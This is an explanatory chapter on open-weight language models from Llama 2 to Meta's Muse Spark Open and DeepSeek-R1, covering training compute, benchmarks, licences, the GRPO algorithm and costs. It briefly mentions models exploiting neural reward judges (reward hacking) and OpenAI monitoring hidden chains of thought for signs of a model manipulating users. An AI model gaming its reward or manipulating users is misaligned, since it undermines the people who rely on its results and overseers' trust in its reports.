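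Meta also paid for the kind of tuning that had distinguished OpenAI's products from OPT and BLOOM. It fine-tuned the base model on 27,540 written examples, then collected over 1.4 million judgments in which people chose the better of two answers. It used these judgments to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The chat model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring one. Meta added ordinary reinforcement learning in the last round.

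Meta's raters compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred Meta's model 36% of the time and ChatGPT about a third of the time, and called the other 31.5% a tie. But the prompts included no coding or reasoning, and the base model was weakest at coding.

Later tests put Llama 2 much further behind. Cloutier and colleagues scaled the scores on four benchmarks so that the best model of the period got 100 on each, then averaged them. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9. The two comparisons don't measure exactly the same thing, because the later one included programming and a harder version of MMLU, and it tested OpenAI's model through the API instead of reusing the March 2023 figures. The later comparison is probably the better guide for someone choosing a model to build on, because it covers more of what OpenAI's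 customers were paying for.

### Mixtral

In December 2023 Mistral AI, a Paris company less than a year old, released Mixtral 8x7B under the Apache 2.0 licence. Two of its three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta. Mixtral is a mixture of experts with about 47 billion parameters, and it uses 13 billion of them for each token. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), it scored 70.6% on MMLU and 58.4% on GSM8K, slightly above GPT-3.5 on both. The chat version scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.32, and Llama 2's chat model scored 6.86.

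A start-up had thus roughly matched GPT-3.5 a year after ChatGPT appeared, using a fraction of Llama 2 70B's computation per token. OpenAI had not told it how to do this. But no open developer came close to GPT-4 in 2023.

### Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024, and its new flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, on 23 July. The flagship was a dense model with a context window of 128,000 tokens. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, of which about half were general text, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*).

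The formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is 45 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, almost a hundred times that of BLOOM, and 1.8 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure depends on outside reports because OpenAI never published the inputs. In one of these reports, from July 2023, SemiAnalysis described a mixture of experts with about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which would put the training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

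If the estimate is about right, Meta used more compute than OpenAI to reach a similar level over a year later. The design may be part of the reason. Mixture-of-experts models usually perform better for a given amount of compute, but Grattafiori and colleagues chose a dense model because it was less likely to become unstable during training.

Meta chose the size by extrapolating from small models, as DeepMind had. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to what Meta built. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice DeepMind's rule of thumb. Meta trained the smaller models far beyond this ratio, as it had with LLaMA, using almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model.

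The run used up to 16,000 H100 chips, the successors of the A100. Meta got roughly 400 trillion operations a second from each chip, a rate at which 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations take about 67 days. During one 54-day period, 419 unexpected faults interrupted training, one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene heavily only three times, because software found the fault and restarted the job from a saved copy. The OPT team had to intervene far more often, with a sixteenth as many chips.

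Grattafiori and colleagues compared the tuned model with the GPT-4 version of January 2024 and with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with reasoning steps | 88.6% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1% | 41.4% | 53.6% |

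On all four, the open model beat GPT-4 and was slightly behind GPT-4o. Human raters preferred GPT-4o's answer 29% of the time and Llama's 19% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. On the composite of Cloutier and colleagues, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 86, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo but below GPT-4o's 95.5. Sixteen months after GPT-4's release, people could download a model of about GPT-4's quality.

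Few of them could run it, because the weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits each and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. Meta therefore also published a version with most of the weights stored in 8 bits, which fits on one such server.

### Money as the obstacle

Little in the Llama 3 paper would have surprised a competitor. The model is a slightly modified standard transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models have used since GPT-3. Grattafiori and colleagues attribute its improvement mainly to better, more varied data and to scale, and they deliberately kept the tuning methods simple. OpenAI had already published the main ideas in its GPT-3 and InstructGPT papers, and DeepMind had published the advice on balancing model size and the amount of training data.

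Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for training Llama 3.1 405B. Renting that much time at $2 to $3 an hour would have cost roughly $60 million to $90 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. EleutherAI had relied on donated computing time and BigScience on a public grant, and neither could have raised that much for a model it would give away. Meta's capital spending in 2024 was about $39 billion, and it was buying the chips anyway, partly for its advertising and recommendation systems.

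Besides money, Meta needed engineers whom few organisations could hire, to filter 15 trillion tokens and keep 16,000 chips working together. The cost of training a comparable model then fell quickly. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model, a fifth of what Meta had used, and Alibaba released it two months after Llama 3.1. By the end of 2024 a developer no longer needed Meta's budget to produce an open model of this quality, but still needed millions of dollars.

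### What the Llama licences allowed

Meta wrote its own licence for each version. The Llama 2 licence let people use, modify and redistribute the model for free, including in commercial products, as long as they avoided a list of banned uses. A company needed separate permission from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 2's release. Meta could refuse for any reason. Because the count was fixed at release, a start-up that later grew past the limit could keep using Llama 2. The clause affected only Meta's largest rivals, such as Google and Apple.

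Another clause, which mattered to many more developers, forbade them to use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A laboratory could not, for instance, use the 70-billion-parameter model to write training examples for a small model of its own design. OpenAI's terms had a similar rule, so developers who wanted to train on a stronger model's answers could not lawfully use Llama 2 as an alternative to OpenAI's models.

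Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, whose licence allowed developers to train other models on its outputs. Developers who distributed such a model had to begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". The change made the 405-billion-parameter model useful even to people who would never serve it to customers. They could rent it for a few days, use it to generate training data, and then run a much smaller model trained on that data.

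Meta's next licences took some rights away. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) took effect on 25 September 2024, with the first Llama models that could process images. Its accompanying use policy withheld the rights to those image models from people living in the European Union and companies based there, though they could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4, whose models all process images, so EU companies had no licence to any of them.

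Meta called all these models open source, and the Open Source Initiative objected within days of the Llama 2 release. The Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against particular users or purposes, and the Llama 2 licence excluded some companies and some uses. In early 2025 the Free Software Foundation, which promotes users' freedom to run and change software, judged the Llama 3.1 licence non-free. Meta answered such criticism by saying that the older definitions did not suit AI models and that nobody had agreed on a new one.

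The dispute had little practical effect on a small firm outside Europe, since the licence allowed it to sell products built on Llama 3.1. But the critics were right that the model should not be called open source. Ordinary open-source licences don't exclude competitors or people in particular places, whereas Llama's users had to check each version's licence for such restrictions.

### Why Meta gave the models away

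Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. Much of the letter is about developers' needs. Zuckerberg wrote that they want to train models on their own data without sending it to a supplier, run them cheaply, and avoid depending on a supplier who can change the terms or the model. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that eventually displaced the closed versions of Unix.

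Zuckerberg was open in the letter about Meta's own interests. He complained that Apple's control of the iPhone had let it tax Meta's apps and block features, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor again for AI. If many companies built on Llama, Meta could also use the tools, improvements and cheaper chips they produced for it. The company had already saved billions by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Zuckerberg argued that giving away one model would sacrifice little advantage, since competitors would soon have equivalents. Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models.

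On safety, the letter argues that outsiders can inspect open models, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use them to hold off smaller bad actors. It also argues that closed weights would not keep the technology from China for long, since a spy could carry them out on a small drive.

Several of these reasons held only under certain conditions. A company that doesn't sell access to its models can afford to give them away, but it may start selling access later. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg had said that deciding whether to release a model would be harder if the model itself became the product. He also said that Meta had not committed to releasing everything, and would keep a model closed if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. The letter did not dwell on these conditions, and predicted that Llama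 models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

### Llama 4

Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 4, which it released on 5 April 2025. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, and both use 17 billion for each token. A third model, Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters, was still in training. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6% of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. That figure excludes the compute for training Behemoth, whose outputs Meta used to teach the smaller models.

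The launch went badly. Meta advertised that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which people could not download. When LMArena tested the released model, it came 32nd. The site's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it. Users also complained of poor results in coding and with long documents. Meta denied a rumour that it had trained on test questions, and blamed some of the uneven quality on hosts that had not yet set the models up properly.

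Maverick also answered directly, without the long chain of reasoning that o1 had introduced and DeepSeek had already made available in an open model. Cloutier and colleagues think Maverick squandered the momentum that open models had gained from DeepSeek. Meta never released Behemoth.

That summer Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

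### Muse Spark, closed and then open

The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and kept it closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. According to *Life After Llama*, the model did well in some tests of health questions and image understanding but poorly in coding and agent work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Meta was therefore withholding a model that did not clearly lead in any of the uses its competitors sold most.

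Developers who had built on Llama saw it as a loss. The engineer Addy Osmani, who collected their reactions, thought competition, safety and regulation gave Meta reasons to be cautious, but he hoped the company would reconsider. Others were more critical, and Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story* quoted Zuckerberg's 2024 letter against the company.

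On 9 July Meta opened a paid API with Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that this was the first time the company had charged for access to its models. One of the 2024 letter's main reasons for releasing models openly no longer applied, since every customer running a free Meta model might now have paid for a closed one.

Meta nevertheless resumed open releases, starting on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a small 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the closed Muse and published under the Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face (2026) welcomed it as a model for private use on local machines. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

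Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October 2026. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)). It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had started selling 71 days earlier, on 5 August. Meta gave the open version further safety training for use without the filters on Meta's own service. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) reports that it shares a base model with the newer Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta held back only the later tuning of that base model.

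In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agent work, about twice the score of the next-best American open model in the table. It had the highest score of all the listed models on MCP-Atlas, in which a model must work out which of 220 tools a task requires. It was behind the Chinese models at coding. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that it scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, while Kimi K3 scored 85. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He thought that it and Reflection's Beam, another new American model, had roughly halved the gap to the best Chinese models. Without those two, more than twenty Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one.

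Meta worked with Apple to run the model on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers, each with 512 GB of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 816 GB and need both machines. At 4 bits, they take up at least 408 GB, which would leave little room for anything else on one machine. According to Digital Matters' *Muse Spark Open* (2026), each token uses only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, which makes the speed tolerable. At 4 bits, the active parameters come to 21 GB, so a Mac that reads 1.2 terabytes a second can produce at most about 57 tokens a second. The same calculation gives about 6 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, which has half as many parameters but uses all of them for every token.

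Unlike the Llama licences, the Muse Model License is aimed at companies that sell the model as a hosted service. By Riley's account, such a company needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software. Products must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. According to Digital Matters, Meta does not intend the model for anyone under 18.

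The new limit applies to ordinary hosting companies, whose services compete directly with Meta's API, whereas the old limit of 700 million users had excluded a few very large companies. Moonshot AI had set the same $20 million threshold for Kimi K3 in July. Some of the seven hosts that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day presumably needed an agreement, and Meta can refuse future ones. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) connects the release with an exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act. The model probably does not qualify, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses.

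Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, whereas in July 2024 it had given away its best model. Wang explained that the company generally does not release its best technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their strongest models secret.

### Depending on one donor

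Users kept the Llama models they already had when Meta changed course, and a firm that was content with Llama 3.1 in 2024 can still use it. But users had counted on the next model. Meta released no successor between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Glimmer in August 2026, so for sixteen months people who had tuned, tested and written software for Llama had no newer model in the family to move to.

Outside developers could only keep tuning the Llama models Meta had already released. Training a new one themselves would have cost tens of millions of dollars, even if they had Llama's training data, which Meta had not published. In August 2025, Nous Research, a small American company, built its Hermes 4 model on Llama 3.1 405B, which was by then thirteen months old.

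Many developers switched to Qwen or DeepSeek. This usually required only small software changes, because the programs that run open models support most model families. Companies that had tuned a model on their own data had to repeat that work and retest the results. Some companies could not use Chinese models because of their customers' or government's rules. They had few strong open models to choose from until October 2026, when another reversal by Meta gave them more options.

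## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI announced o1, and models of GPT-4's quality were no longer close to the frontier on hard problems. OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 AIME, an invitational mathematics exam for the best American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o got 9.3% right, o1-preview 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, 74.4%. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

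### What OpenAI published about o1

OpenAI published two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one showing that it rose steadily as OpenAI spent more compute on reinforcement learning, and the other that it rose as the finished model spent more compute thinking before it answered. Both graphs plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text, as Meta did. The graphs suggested that they could also train an existing model to reason for longer.

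Human evaluators preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's reinforcement learning algorithm, training problems, rewards or size. It published a few complete chains of thought from o1-preview as examples, but customers saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the raw text for signs that the model was, for instance, manipulating a user. This would work only if the model was not trained to make that text presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the raw text. Epoch AI later pointed out that this text could help a competitor considerably, since fairly little fine-tuning on such reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

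Other developers therefore knew that reinforcement learning could produce long chains of thought in which a model corrects itself, but they had to work out how to do it.

### The V3 base model

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021 and spun off its AI research in May 2023. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's staff at about 150. In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. V3 scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, almost level with GPT-4o and well above Llama 3.1 405B.

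DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Meta had used, but with far fewer active parameters:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 9% of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The saving came from several design choices, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one expert that processes every token and 256 others, of which the router picks eight. To spread the work evenly, the training program adjusts a correction added to each expert's score after every step, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. The run used 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. They compute as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly, so DeepSeek wrote software that sent data between chips while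 they were calculating. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model during training, which Meta's OPT team had done repeatedly.

The pretraining text consisted of web pages and e-books, with a large amount of mathematics and code. Nature published a version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. In the supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text deliberately.

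### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on written examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work or change their minds. The prompt required only that the model write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

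The reward came from simple rules. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 if they matched and 0 if not. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for using the markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct. It also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that in long training runs a model learns to exploit the network's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

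In each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. The model hardly used "wait" early in training but used it often after about step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this self-evolution, but accuracy and length also jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

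R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked examples, but its base model was pretrained on a great many solutions. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's reasoning ability partly to this pretraining, since the base model could already produce plausible attempts and reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

To decide whether to make an attempt more or less likely, the training program has to compare the attempt's reward with the model's usual reward on the same question. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. That network is typically about as large as the model. Predicting the reward is also especially hard with long reasoning, because the model may later abandon what it has written.

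DeepSeek had published an alternative in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves the memory an extra set of weights would take up, but usually requires many more answers per question.

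The advantage A of answer number i, which has reward rᵢ, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and only the accuracy reward counts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add to zero.

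| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no wrong answers |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare failure on an easy question. If the answers are all right or all wrong, each has the average reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. To avoid dividing by zero, programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

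Training then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

objective = average over the group of [ min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability the updated model gives answer i, divided by the probability the model gave that answer when it wrote it. Before any update, every ρ is 1. In the example, making a correct answer 10% more likely raises its term from 1.73 to 1.90, and making a wrong one 10% less likely raises its term from −0.58 to −0.52. The model therefore shifts towards the answers that did better than average. In practice, many programs calculate ρ separately for each token but give every token in an answer the same advantage, so they also reward wrong steps in a correct answer.

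The "clip" function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit, which prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much in one update. DeepSeek used a very loose limit for R1, with ε at 10, so a good answer can become eleven times as likely before further increases stop improving the objective. DeepSeek found that a tighter limit made the model worse and a looser one could make training unstable.

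D penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. It equals u − ln u − 1, where u is the probability the reference copy gives to the answer divided by the probability the updated model gives to it. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

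DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model. GRPO did considerably better than PPO with its common default settings, but PPO nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefits were therefore that it needed less compute and was easier to run. Other developers have since simplified it further. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, so Dr. GRPO leaves that step out. DAPO skips groups whose standard deviation is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three methods as different uses of the standard deviation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies models that use tools for mathematics, keeps the advantage formula but drops the penalty D.

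The formula also shows why the base model matters. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, the average for V3's base model on AIME, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one success. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, 15% of groups will, and most of the computing time is wasted. Epoch AI considered getting a good, cheap base model to be most of the difficulty in making such training work.

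### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it had learned little about writing or general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems, starting again from V3's base model.

In the cold-start stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable chains of thought. To produce them, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct answers in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of the answers in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this largely to make the product more pleasant to use, but warned that reasoning written in the first person could lead users to trust the model too much.

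DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, using the same rules as for R1-Zero plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered coding scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the text easier to read.

For the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model answer many questions and kept the good answers. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. According to its own settings, DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3's base model on these examples, although *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this step as further training of the model that wrote the answers. The reasoning ability passed to a fresh copy of the base model entirely as written text, and DeepSeek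 used the same text to train six smaller models.

The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, on both reasoning and general requests. For general requests, where no program could check the answer, DeepSeek used reward models that scored helpfulness and safety. It limited these preference rewards to the final 400 steps. In longer runs the helpfulness score had kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

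| Model | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions (IFEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 1,444 |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 1,534 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 1,687 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 1,746 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 2,029 |

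R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It scored lower on GPQA (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The four stages mainly turned a specialised reasoner into a usable assistant, although they also made it much better at programming.

R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, sometimes reasoned at length about simple questions, and could switch to English when users wrote in languages other than English or Chinese. Putting examples in the prompt, the technique that had made GPT-3 useful, consistently made R1's answers worse, so DeepSeek advised users to describe the problem without examples.

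### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the API was hard to use from mainland China.

| Benchmark | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |
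| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and competitive programming, but was clearly behind on GPQA, factual knowledge and code editing. Epoch AI found that o1 led on six of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek published both models' scores. It judged the models comparable for most uses, but expected o1 to be somewhat better overall because developers tend to publish the tests that suit their own models. Patel and colleagues accused DeepSeek of leaving out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. That is an overstatement, since several of the published scores favour o1, but they were right that R1 was worse than o1 in many cases.

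The mathematics scores were probably not due to memorised answers. The 2024 AIME took place before DeepSeek finished collecting V3's pretraining text, so the text could have included its questions. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with test questions, but admitted that this would miss paraphrases. R1 also scored 70% on the 2025 exam, which is a better check because it took place after R1's release.

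Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests themselves instead of relying on published scores. Their composite for this period includes AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult specialist questions. R1's initial gap of 12.1 points on the composite closed only with R1-0528, which DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025.

According to DeepSeek, R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens to reason through each AIME question, compared with 12,000 for the original R1, and its score on the 2025 exam rose to 87.5%. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* lists a rise on GPQA Diamond from 71.5% to 81.0%, but a small fall on SimpleQA. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 63.5% to 73.3%, VentureBeat reported. DeepSeek attributed the improvement to more compute and better algorithms after pretraining, which fits the pattern in OpenAI's graphs. But OpenAI had released o3 in April, so the model R1-0528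 caught up with was no longer the best available.

DeepSeek did less well on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. A model writes a program to solve each problem, and the best of its five tries counts. The tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that neither R1 nor R1-0528 had caught up with o1. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 were only roughly level with DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched it on these tasks. The paper calls its conclusions tentative because there were so few models to compare.

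The two results are compatible because they reflect different skills. The composite draws on public tests with short, checkable answers, similar to the problems DeepSeek used in training. WeirdML requires a model to understand unfamiliar data and write a working program to handle it. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on practical software work because running the tests took too long, and it acknowledged that R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. R1 matched o1 on contest problems at release, but neither R1 nor R1-0528 fully matched o1's ability to apply its reasoning to less familiar work.

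### What V3 and R1 cost

News reports in January 2025 often put R1's cost at about $6 million. That figure came from the V3 report, which gives $5.576 million for V3 and does not include R1's reasoning training. DeepSeek disclosed R1's own training cost only in the Nature version, eight months after the release. Both figures are calculated by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

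| Training run | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The additional training for R1 cost $294,000, or 5% of the total. Some headlines presented this as the whole cost of the model. CTV News, carrying a Reuters story, said that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which leaves out the training of the base model, V3, and the 198 hours for R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly described the $294,000 as additional to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

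Neither figure includes the work that led up to the final runs. The V3 report excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data from its cost figure. *How DeepSeek Did It* mentions salaries, data collection and failed runs as other missing costs. The $294,000 for R1 also leaves out DeepSeek's first trials of the method, on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips.

Critics objected to how people used the $6 million figure. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, called it wildly misleading as a price for R1, as Fortune (2025) reported. Patel and colleagues compared using it that way to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and estimated its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. These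 outside estimates cover machines that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer and used for trading, research and serving customers. They reflect the cost of building a company that could make R1, whereas DeepSeek's figures cover only the final training runs.

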